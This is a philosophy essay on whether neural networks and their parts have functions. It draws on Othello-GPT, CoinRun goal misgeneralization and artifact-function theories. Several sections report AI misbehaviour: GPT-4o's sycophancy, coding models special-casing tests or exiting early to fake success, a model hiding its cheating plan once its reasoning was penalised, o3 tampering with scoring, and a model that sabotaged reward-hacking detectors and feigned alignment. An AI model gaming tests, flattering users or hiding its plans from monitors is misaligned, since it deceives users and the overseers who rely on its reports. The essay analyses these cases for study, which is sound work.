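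Li's team also left out of training every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. The network still predicted moves in those games as accurately as in the others, which it could hardly have done by memorising sequences.

These experiments show what the internal states do now, which is enough to attribute a causal-role function to them. A selected-effects theorist also needs to know that training kept the states because they track the board. The interventions are indirect evidence of this, since a state that now helps the network predict moves probably helped it during training too. Observing how training selects a mechanism would be better evidence.

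Nanda and colleagues came close to doing so in a 2023 study of a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. It then developed a general method that treats numbers as points on a circle, and after about 10,000 passes through the training set it also solved sums it had not seen. The parts that stored memorised answers then faded away. Training used weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a method that needed smaller weights had an advantage. One mechanism displaced another that had been doing the same job, which is about as close as gradient descent is likely to get to Garson's competition between synapses.

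Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining can select for world-tracking states in limited domains. Othello has fixed pieces and exact rules, and every recorded game obeys them, so a network cannot predict the moves well while getting the board wrong. Ordinary text doesn't have to match the facts it describes. In the Great Wall example, a state that tracks what people write lowers the loss more than one that tracks what astronauts can see. If training selected for tracking anything there, it selected for tracking a common belief. That people hold this belief is a fact about the world outside the text, but not the one a user is asking about.

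Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that something like selection happens while a model reads a prompt. They describe the model as optimising for a task that it infers from examples in the prompt, and they think this process selects patterns of activity that suit the task. In a study by Patel and Pavlick, for example, GPT-3 saw a few colour words paired with numerical codes and could then supply codes for other colours. "Selects" seems too strong, because the weights stay fixed and the patterns last only while the model is processing that text. Millikan's derived functions fit the case better. If pretraining kept a mechanism because it adapts the model's predictions to the examples in a text, then the state it produces for this list of colours has a derived function, like the chameleon's pattern on a particular plant.

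### Errors that fit the prediction task

If a mechanism's history explains its function, it may also explain its errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted the errors of language models from the task the models were trained to do. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

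One test of language models used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Models also did better on common versions of a task, such as the shift of 13 that is popular on the internet, than on equally difficult but rare versions, such as a shift of 2.

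A follow-up paper in 2024 tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It was far better overall, especially at rare versions of common tasks, but it decoded 92 per cent of the most likely messages and only 47 per cent of the least likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely messages. Both models are out of date, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in current systems.

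McCoy's results show that pretraining still shapes a model's behaviour after post-training, which GPT-4 and o1-preview had both been through. These errors are weaker evidence that the models' only function is still to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention McCoy's work and argue that sensitivity to patterns in text can be a means of reaching other goals, because those patterns carry so much information about the world. Similarly, some visual illusions probably arise because the visual system relies on what scenes are usually like, but nobody infers that the function of vision is to guess typical scenes instead of seeing what is there.

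### Functions that come with the words

Grindrod connects pretraining to function differently. He doubts that language models have anything like thoughts with meanings of their own, but argues that their words can be meaningful because a word's meaning depends on a language that already exists. He uses Millikan's theory as one way of showing this.

A language model's use of "green", Millikan's example, seems to meet her test for copying. If English speakers had used some other word for the colour, the model would have learned to produce that word. The "green" in its output therefore belongs to the same family as the "green" in human conversation, and it has the same function of telling hearers about a colour.

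This also applies when the shop's chatbot wrongly agrees that sale items are refundable. English sentences like this persist largely because they pass on true information. This one was false, so it didn't perform that function, even if the predictor performed its own.

It does not follow that the chatbot itself is for telling the truth. A printing press that prints "poison" on a label copies a word whose function is to warn people, but the press's function is to print. Grindrod's route is therefore compatible with the text-prediction argument, at least as a claim about the whole model, because the model could be for predicting text even though the text it produces is for something else.

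### What post-training adds

Post-training gives a model standards that do not reduce to matching existing text. When developers train on examples of good answers, they use the same loss as in pretraining, so the model is still predicting text, though from a collection that somebody has chosen or written for the purpose. The larger change comes with ratings. The second network, which learns to predict the raters' rankings, gives each answer a score, *r*, so that

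probability that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The reinforcement learning that follows usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

*Direct preference optimisation* does without the second network. For each pair of answers, let *d* be the amount by which the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since the start of this stage, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. The loss on the pair is

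−log(1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)))

where β is a positive number the developers choose. At the start *d* is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer has since become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *d* is about 1.39, and with β at 1 the loss is about 0.22.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about post-training. They imagine judges who rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Direct preference optimisation then makes true answers more likely, and the internal states that help the model produce them persist because they carry information about the world. Such a state has a function whose success depends on how the world is. It has this function because training kept it for tracking facts, so it can have the function even if the model often makes mistakes.

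Grindrod objects that later training is a "relatively marginal procedure" and is not why language models are impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their outputs have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive an output is and whether it has meaning are separate questions. Their answer is convincing for functions, since a small change can give something a new function. The makers of Play-Doh changed rather little about a wallpaper cleaner when they turned it into a toy. Later training also isn't always marginal. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

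Another objection is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Training would then select for states that track the raters' opinions, and those states would track the truth only because raters are often right. The same problem arises with the toad, which snaps at small, dark, moving things and survives because many of them are flies. Neander says that the toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving things, while other philosophers say that they represent flies or food.

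The toad's history may not settle the question of function, and the chatbot's may not either as long as raters' opinions match the facts. But if raters mistakenly rewarded a confident falsehood repeatedly during training, whatever state produces it persisted because they approved of it, regardless of the facts. The objection is weaker when the score comes from running the model's code, because a program that crashes fails its test whatever anyone believes.

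Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate the contributions of pretraining and preference training. One model goes through both. Another goes through pretraining only but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights. They hold that the second model's states have whatever functions pretraining can give but lack those that the first model's states got from preference training, even though the two models would answer every question alike.

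### Written targets

Some developers also write down how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. Such a document affects the weights only when it influences the examples or scores used in training.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model using written principles. The model wrote an answer, criticised it against a principle and revised it, and the developers trained the model on the revised answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and judged which fitted a principle better. The developers used those judgments to train a scoring network, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which the model learns the content of written rules and reasons about them before it answers. A grading model that can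 read the rules scores the results.

In both methods the feedback comes from a model's judgment of whether an answer fits the text. So if feedback confers functions, a sentence in the document matters only as far as it changed those judgments. A rule that applied to no training prompt would describe what the developers want, and it might affect the model's behaviour indirectly, but it would not have selected anything. If the grader consistently misread a rule, training would select for answers that fit the misreading.

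### Whether later training replaces earlier functions

Godfrey-Smith's rule, that a trait's function depends on why selection maintained it recently, seems to make the last stage of training decisive. This is plausible for the model as a whole. Shanahan holds that even after post-training, a language model's function is to indicate what words are likely to come next. The model does still produce a probability for every token. But when reinforcement learning scores a new answer, no existing text supplies the correct next token. Training adjusts the probabilities in response to the scores, and they no longer have to match the frequencies in any collection of text. If a model's latest training scored it only for solving programming problems, the most recent reason for its current behavior is that it solved them.

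Parts of the system often carry over from pretraining, because post-training starts from the pretrained weights and a mechanism that helped to predict text often helps to produce good answers too. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model keeps track of which object is in which box after reading a short description. They found that the model and versions of it that had been trained further used largely the same circuit, and that the further training had mainly improved one of the circuit's steps.

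Under Godfrey-Smith's rule, a circuit that keeps track of boxes retains that immediate function after post-training, and only the later links of the chain change. Tracking the boxes lowered the prediction loss in pretraining, and in post-training it earns better scores. Similarly, hearts kept the function of pumping when the ancestors of land animals left the water, although the animals' way of life changed. Other mechanisms may gain a new function, as the penguin's flipper did. For example, a pretrained state that registers whether an expert or a novice wrote a text could help an assistant sound like an expert.

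The rule works less well for mechanisms that later training leaves almost unchanged. Suppose that pretraining gave a model a circuit for continuing records of chess games, and that no prompt in post-training involves chess. The gradients for those weights are close to zero unless other tasks use them, so the weights barely change. An ostrich's useless wings can shrink over generations through mutation, but unused weights don't degrade by themselves. The circuit still works when a user types in the first ten moves of a game.

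It would be strange if this circuit lost its function because nobody tested it during the last weeks of training. Griffiths's version of the rule has the same problem when no mutants have appeared for selection to remove. The sensible fix is to base each part's function on the last period in which feedback acted on that part. One model would then contain parts whose functions come from different stages, much as a body contains organs that evolved at very different times.

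Developers also deliberately protect earlier abilities. Training usually includes a penalty for departing from the earlier model, which makes similarity to that model part of what is rewarded. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning, its performance on some standard language tasks fell, and the researchers reduced the drop by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. So even at the last stage, predicting text was still one of the effects that feedback maintained.

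### When use feeds back

A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so deployment alone selects nothing inside the network. A chatbot could handle a million parcel returns without any of its circuits acquiring a function as a result. Feedback from use matters if developers train on it or it affects which models they keep.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.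 It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Training can come to favour flattery even if nobody wants it to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives 1 to a frank answer and 0 to a flattering one, while users' ratings give 0.4 to the frank answer and 0.9 to the flattering one. If ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.18. If the ratings stay the same but make up four-fifths of the total, the frank answer scores 0.52 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery.

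Users also influenced the decision to release the model. According to OpenAI, the update did well in its automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The public reaction then led OpenAI to restore the earlier version. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't measure how much of the change came from the ratings, so the episode shows only that ratings from use can help to shape a model's weights.

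The buttons reinforced whatever earned approval from users. If agreeing with people did that, then on a selected-effects theory, winning approval is at least part of what the new tendency to agree was for. The withdrawal did not change this, since it removed the updated model without retraining it. After the withdrawal, the restored version was in use partly because it flattered people less.

Users can also affect more directly which model survives. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Competing models share a limited supply of computers and customers, so they come close to being a population in Garson's sense, and GPT-4o stayed in service partly because of how it talked to people. That gives a selected-effects theorist a reason to say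 that the model's manner had acquired the function of keeping users attached to it, even though its weights had not changed since the company withdrew it.

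## When the effect that was reinforced is not the one intended

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give good answers, and the thumbs-up button rewarded answers that people liked. Training signals often favour several effects at once, because the effect developers want usually occurs together with others. A selected-effects theorist then has to say which of these effects training selected. Most begin with the distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it, which the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*.

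*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes Sober's illustration, a toy with four platforms, one below another, whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. Balls of different sizes and colours start at the top. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and these happen to be the green ones. There was selection of the green balls, since they are the same balls as the small ones. But there was selection for smallness only, because the balls got through on account of their size.

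Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it in organisms. There is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, and selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There was therefore selection of both pumping hearts and thumping hearts, but selection for pumping only. A trait's function depends on what there was selection for, so the heart's function is to pump.

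Luque thinks the toy misleadingly presents selection as a filter, since one type can spread through a population without anything being removed. In his computer version, a blue ball makes two copies of itself in each generation and a red ball of the same size makes one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. There was selection for being blue, because color sets the rate of copying, but not for size. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on filtering, and it can apply to gradient descent, which adjusts a network without discarding anything.

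Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that if two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot be for one and not the other, because it has no mind with which to prefer one. Sober (2010) replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that selection for a trait is a causal relation like any other. His opponents accept that one can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a glass makes people drunk by trying each without the other. Biologists can likewise separate a heart's pumping from its thumping by blocking one while the other continues.

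Sober's answer works for hearts because the thump contributed nothing to survival. It is harder to apply when both effects helped to cause the selection.

### What the frog's detector is for

Like toads, frogs hunt by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and they will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether selection favoured the frog's detector for picking out flies, food or small dark moving things. They call this problem *indeterminacy*. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory has this problem if it allows several answers where science and common sense allow only one.

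Sober's distinction does not remove the problem. In the toy, only size affected which balls got through, but the frog got food by responding to small dark things, so both effects caused the detector to spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of an antelope gene that alters haemoglobin. The animals take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, find richer pasture and leave more offspring. Every step helped to cause the gene's success, and any of them could be called its function.

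Millikan's answer depends on the system that uses the detector's signal to catch prey. In the past, this system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed. So the signal means that there is frog food at that place, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

One objection is that the frog needed more than food to benefit from its catch. The fly also had to be free of disease, and there had to be no crow nearby. Millikan's reasoning therefore seems to imply that the signal means something like "healthy food with no crow nearby". *How Frogs See the World* makes a different objection, that a theory should ascribe the content that the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour need. Those explanations refer to small, dark, moving things, not to frog food.

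The philosopher Paul Pietroski objects with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and no kimu ever represents red. Yet a kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence, arguing that a theory has to allow for states that represent properties an animal cannot perceive, such as being nutritious.

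Neander argues that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving thing", because selection favoured the detector's disposition to respond to such things. Selection could not have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog's eyes or brain ever had one. Her answer avoids the problems raised by the crow and the disease, and it implies that the kimu do see red.

Neander's account also implies that a frog snapping at a pellet has seen correctly, and some philosophers have worried that this leaves too little room for error. She can still call it a misperception when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. In the pellet case, she can say that the frog's vision worked but its feeding did not.

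That last point suggests that the two answers are less opposed than they look, at least as claims about function. The visual part of the system may be for registering small dark things, and the whole system for feeding the frog. Philosophers still disagree about what the signal *means*, and *Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) is a recent contribution to that debate. Papineau and Dennett both think there may be no single right answer for an animal as simple as a frog.

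### The agent that ran past the coin

Such cases are common in trained networks. Machine-learning researchers call one version the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' posture. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes it as a network's reliance on subtle features of its data that do not hold up outside that data.

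The best-known example in reinforcement learning comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. It earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, a coin worth 10 points lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which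 an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one that earned its reward.

The researchers also asked what the agents were pursuing instead. These agents have two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to touching the wall, but in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. Although the two parts had learned from the same rewards in the same levels, they responded to different things.

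Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also found that an agent learned to go for the coin, wherever it was placed, if the coin's position in training had varied within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. Langosco and colleagues had already found that agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so losing the reward in perhaps only about one training level in a hundred was enough to change what the agent learned.

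*CoinRun* (2023) measures how often these accidental successes occur. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also tested a method that lets an agent continue learning in the new levels without any information about reward. An agent using this method turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

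On Millikan's approach, the agent's habit of running right was selected for getting coins, not only for running right. Running right earned a reward only because there was a coin at the end, just as snapping helped the frog only when there was food. An agent that runs past the coin therefore fails to do what its habit is for, as the researchers also thought.

On Neander's approach, a part of the agent can have the function of responding to the coin only if it was sensitive to the coin during training, and the tests suggest that the actor and critic were barely sensitive to it. The agent is a real counterpart of the kimu, with the end of the level in place of the red flag. Its perception works properly, but the place it runs to no longer contains a coin.

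Another of Langosco's games resembles the antelope's gene. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key increased the reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been reinforced only as a means of opening chests, so a selected-effects theorist can say that the extra keys serve no purpose, even if the agent now seems to seek keys for their own sake.

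### When the training signal itself rewards the wrong thing

In these games the reward was correct, so an agent that ran past the coin scored badly by the standard that had trained it. In *reward hacking*, a system scores well on the training signal without doing the intended task. Langosco and colleagues point out this difference in a footnote, and it matters for function. In CoinRun the wanted and unwanted effects occurred together throughout training, so the theorist had to choose between them. In reward hacking the unwanted effect occurs without the wanted one during training, and training reinforces it.

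Suppose a coding model has to write a program that gives the number of days in any month. The automatic tests check January 2023, April 2023 and February 2024. The model could work out the rule for leap years. It could instead write a program that gives 31, 30 and 29 for those three months and 0 for any other, which programmers call *special-casing*. This program is wrong for every month outside the tests, but it passes all of them, so training reinforces whatever in the model produced it.

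Special-casing caused the tests to pass, passing the tests caused the reward, and the reward is why the disposition is there. On the selected-effects theory, special-casing is therefore a function of the part of the model responsible for it, and that part is working as it should when the model does the same to a customer's program. The theory's main advantage was that it could explain malfunction, yet here it seems to imply that nothing has malfunctioned.

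*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a real case of such training. A model being trained on coding tasks found ways to make tests appear to succeed. One was to end the program with a success code before all the tests had run. The model often stated its plan in the reasoning it wrote before acting. When the researchers penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to leave the plan out and continued to cheat.

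Models can also cheat after training is finished. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with or exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, about 30 per cent. The figure was 0.7 per cent on a larger set of more general tasks. METR thought the difference might arise because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Such results suggest that training rewarded a disposition to cheat, but outsiders cannot check this without the training records.

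The fullest evidence about training comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They took a pretrained model and pretrained it further on text that included descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement on coding tasks from Anthropic's training of its Claude models, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

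At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so these figures don't show how released models behave.

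Sober's distinction has an odd result when applied to this model. Cheating earned rewards, so there was selection for cheating. Sabotage earned none and increased only because it came along with cheating, so there was selection of sabotage but not for it. Cheating would therefore be a function, while sabotage, the worst behaviour in the study, would be a side effect like the heart's thump.

One could say that training selected something broader, such as a readiness to ignore what the user wants, which would include both cheating and sabotage. Another part of the study supports this. The researchers repeated the training with a line added to the model's instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The added line gives the model permission to cheat, whereas without it cheating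 defies the request. A record of which programs earned rewards would look nearly the same in both runs, yet the runs produced different dispositions, so the rewarded outputs alone are not enough to determine what was selected.

### Can special-casing still be a fault?

Defenders of selected-effects theories can try to avoid the conclusion by describing the selected effect more coarsely. They might say that the model was selected for passing tests, and that special-casing is one way to pass them. This description is probably right if one mechanism produces both honest and dishonest solutions. But it doesn't make special-casing a fault, because a special-cased program does pass its tests. Special-casing would be a fault only if the selected effect included something that special-cased programs lack, such as correctness. The programs were incorrect whenever special-casing was rewarded, so correctness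 cannot be part of what special-casing was selected for.

A more promising reply appeals to the conditions under which the training signal tracked the task, as Millikan appeals to the conditions in which the frog's ancestors benefited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training rewarded 1,000 programs, of which 980 were correct and 20 special-cased the tests. If a single mechanism for passing tests produced them all, then 98 per cent of the time it passed by writing a correct program. One might conclude that the mechanism's function is to write correct programs, and that the other 20 were mistakes the tests failed to catch.

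The comparison with the frog fails, however, because food kept the frogs alive and a pellet gave them nothing, whereas a special-cased program earned as much reward as a correct one. The mechanism stayed in the model because its programs passed the tests, and the correctness of the 980 correct programs mattered only as a means of passing. Millikan's approach therefore supports the designers in CoinRun, where the reward depended on the coin, and counts against them in reward hacking, where the reward depended only on the tests. The reply is better for a model that starts cheating only after training. That model's habit of satisfying tests was rewarded only when the program was correct, and its special-casing has no history of success.

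The remaining reply is based on the function of the training process, which engineers run to obtain models that write working code. On Millikan's theory, a product can inherit a function from whatever produced it, as the chameleon's pattern does from its skin. Millikan adds that a producer sometimes works under abnormal conditions, and that its products may then be malformed and unable to perform the functions they inherit. A test that a useless program can pass looks like an abnormal condition for training. The special-casing mechanism would then be a malformed product that inherited the function of writing correct code.

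This is the only one of the replies that makes special-casing a fault even when training rewarded it. However, the purpose of the training process comes from the engineers, so the standard comes from them and no longer from selection among the model's behaviours. The reply also leaves the mechanism with two conflicting functions, one inherited from the training process and one acquired by passing tests. Garson was willing to accept conflicting functions in a similar case, that of the brain structures that addictive drugs produce. A theorist who accepts them here can say that the model malfunctions in one respect and functions properly in another. That seems a fair description of the case, but it leaves open which function should count when the developers call the model faulty.

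### What an experiment can settle

Two effects that always occur together can be separated, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does the same for coding models. It alters the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, for instance by changing an expected answer by one, so that a model can pass only by violating the instructions. On one such set of problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. The wording of the request also had a large effect. On another set, telling the model to stop and report a faulty test instead of working around it reduced the pass rate to about 1 per cent.

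As with Othello-GPT, such experiments show only what a model does now, and training may have reinforced its dispositions for a different reason. An agent that now runs past coins may have learned to run right only because coins used to be at the end. GPT-5's tendency to satisfy a wrong test does not show that training ever rewarded it for doing so. Models can pick up a habit from pretraining text or as a by-product of other training, as the Anthropic model did with sabotage.

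An agent's present behaviour is still evidence about what training selected it for. If a finished agent does not respond to coins, and has not lost its sensitivity to them since training, then by Neander's reasoning training cannot have selected it for responding to them. The reverse inference is weaker, because a response the agent has now may have played no part in selection during training. Sober similarly says of biology that experiments on living organisms help to reveal the causes at work in selection, though he accepts that questions about past populations are historical.

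Researchers who study networks are much better placed than biologists, since they know exactly what earned a reward and can run the training again. In CoinRun, they know that touching the coin earned the points, but not which of the agent's internal responses led it there. They could take a checkpoint from the middle of training, disable whatever responds to the end wall, and measure how much reward the agent loses on ordinary levels, where the coin is still beside the wall. This is the equivalent of muffling the heart's thump, and it tests what was earning the reward at that stage instead of what the agent does when someone moves the coin. A large loss would be good evidence that training was reinforcing the response to the wall. A small loss would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the network might have made up for the missing response, as in the Hydra effect.

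## Functions given by designers, deployers and users

An engineer who catches a coding model writing code that special-cases its tests calls this a fault because she wanted working programs, regardless of what the tests rewarded. She treats the model like other artifacts, whose functions seem to come from the people who make and use them. Philosophers of technology have several theories of how people's purposes give things functions, though most of these theories were developed with tools and machines in mind.

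### Makers, users and plans

On the simplest theory, an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. This accounts for malfunction, since a corkscrew that snaps on its first cork was still meant to pull corks. It also explains how a new invention can have a function. The first corkscrew was for pulling corks before it had pulled any, even though there were no earlier corkscrews whose success could explain its function.

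Makers can be wrong, however, about what a thing can do. The builder of a perpetual-motion machine intends it to run forever, but it would be odd to conclude that this is its function and that every such machine has been faulty. Users can also give a thing a different function from the one its maker intended, as children did when they played with Play-Doh, which was originally made to clean wallpaper.

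Beth Preston argued in "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998) that we need two notions of function for both organisms and artifacts. The first, taken from Millikan, is proper function, which a thing has because of what led people or nature to reproduce its kind. The second, close to Cummins's notion, is *system function*, the job that a thing now does in some larger arrangement. An old teaspoon on a potter's bench may have the system function of smoothing clay, while its proper function is still to stir tea. If manufacturers began making teaspoons because potters bought them, smoothing clay would become a proper function of those spoons.

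On Preston's view, a new invention has no proper function. The first telephone would have had only a system function until people made more telephones because the early ones worked. Preston accepts this, but Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes reject it. In a 2003 paper they challenged theories that base artifact functions on history alone, pointing out that there is no agreed theory of how artifacts descend from one another, as there is for organisms. They also argued that any theory of artifact functions should separate proper functions from accidental ones, allow for malfunction, give the function some basis in the thing's physical make-up, and assign the expected functions to new inventions.

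A purely historical theory has most trouble with inventions. Engineers can say what a wholly new kind of aeroplane part is for before its first flight. A defender of the theory can count the engineers' reasons as part of the history, but then those reasons, rather than any past success, fix the function.

Houkes and Vermaas went on to develop a theory of their own, which they set out in the book *Technical Functions* (2010). It relies on the idea of a *use plan*, a series of actions, some of them involving the artifact, by which someone can reach a goal. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. In simplified form, someone may ascribe to an artifact the function of φ-ing, relative to a use plan, when three conditions hold:

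1. She believes that the artifact can φ, and that the plan works partly because it does.
2. She can justify these beliefs, for example by tests or engineering knowledge.
3. The people who developed the plan chose the artifact for its ability to φ and told others about the plan.

The perpetual-motion machine fails the second condition, but the first telephone can meet all three, because its inventor chose its parts for good reasons and showed other people how to use it. The theory combines intentions, causal contribution and the history of the design, and Capraru classes it with the etiological theories.

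This account also applies to a whole chatbot. The shop's plan is for a customer to type a question, read the reply and send the parcel back. The shop believes that the chatbot can state the returns policy and has tested it on some typical questions. It chose the chatbot for that ability, and its website tells customers how to use it. Nobody has to know how the chatbot finds the answer, just as a kettle's owner doesn't have to understand electricity.

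### Parts that nobody designed

Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, observes that engineers assume that both their artifacts and the components have functions. This assumption is unproblematic for a car, because engineers chose every part, such as the gasket that seals a joint in the engine, for what it does.

The designers of a neural network don't choose what every part of it does. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which assesses credit applicants. Its designers choose its training data and how to score its results, but not its inner workings. Engineers do design some things inside a network, and the general job of a language model's attention blocks is an intended function in the ordinary sense. But they do not decide what the attention block in layer 18 will do with the information it collects.

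Hurshman argues in his 2024 article "Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?" that engineers' intentions do not give functions to the components of an opaque network. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports the argument, such intentions give a component a function only if the engineers have the necessary beliefs about what it does, and the engineers of an opaque network lack those beliefs. The argument leaves open whether the components have functions from their selection in training or from their present causal roles.

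The first premise agrees with Houkes and Vermaas's theory, on which a person who ascribes a function to a thing must have beliefs about what it can do. The second premise is true of most components, but researchers have worked out what some of them do. Cammarata and colleagues, for example, studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and now know what they do. If beliefs were enough to give a component a function, the detectors would have gained one during the study, long after training had ended. Houkes and Vermaas can avoid this result because nobody chose the detectors for their ability to detect curves.

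The situation changes if engineers act on what they learn. They might find one component in the shop's chatbot that makes it agree with whatever the customer claims and another that checks the claim against the shop's policy, then disable the first and deliberately keep the second. The second component is then in the chatbot partly because someone knew what it did, as the gasket is in the engine. As engineers get better at editing networks, their intentions could explain the presence of more components, so Hurshman's argument applies less to some networks than to others.

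### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a way for intentions to give functions to components that nobody understands. The programme for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference (ESPP 2026) lists it as a talk by Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen on 2 July. In June 2026 his PhilPeople page did not list a longer version of the argument, so the abstract is the main statement of it.

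Williams defines deployment functions for whole systems and for their components. A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system. Only the definition for whole systems mentions anyone's purposes. The definition for components is based on what they contribute, as in Cummins's account, but it counts only contributions to something that people want the system to do.

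Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers have traced this to minerals that form plate-like structures resistant to fracture. The Romans could not have known about these microscopic structures. Williams holds that the minerals nevertheless had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted, concrete that withstood the sea. Similarly, a component in the shop's chatbot could have the function of registering that a customer is asking about a sale item, though no engineer has noticed it.

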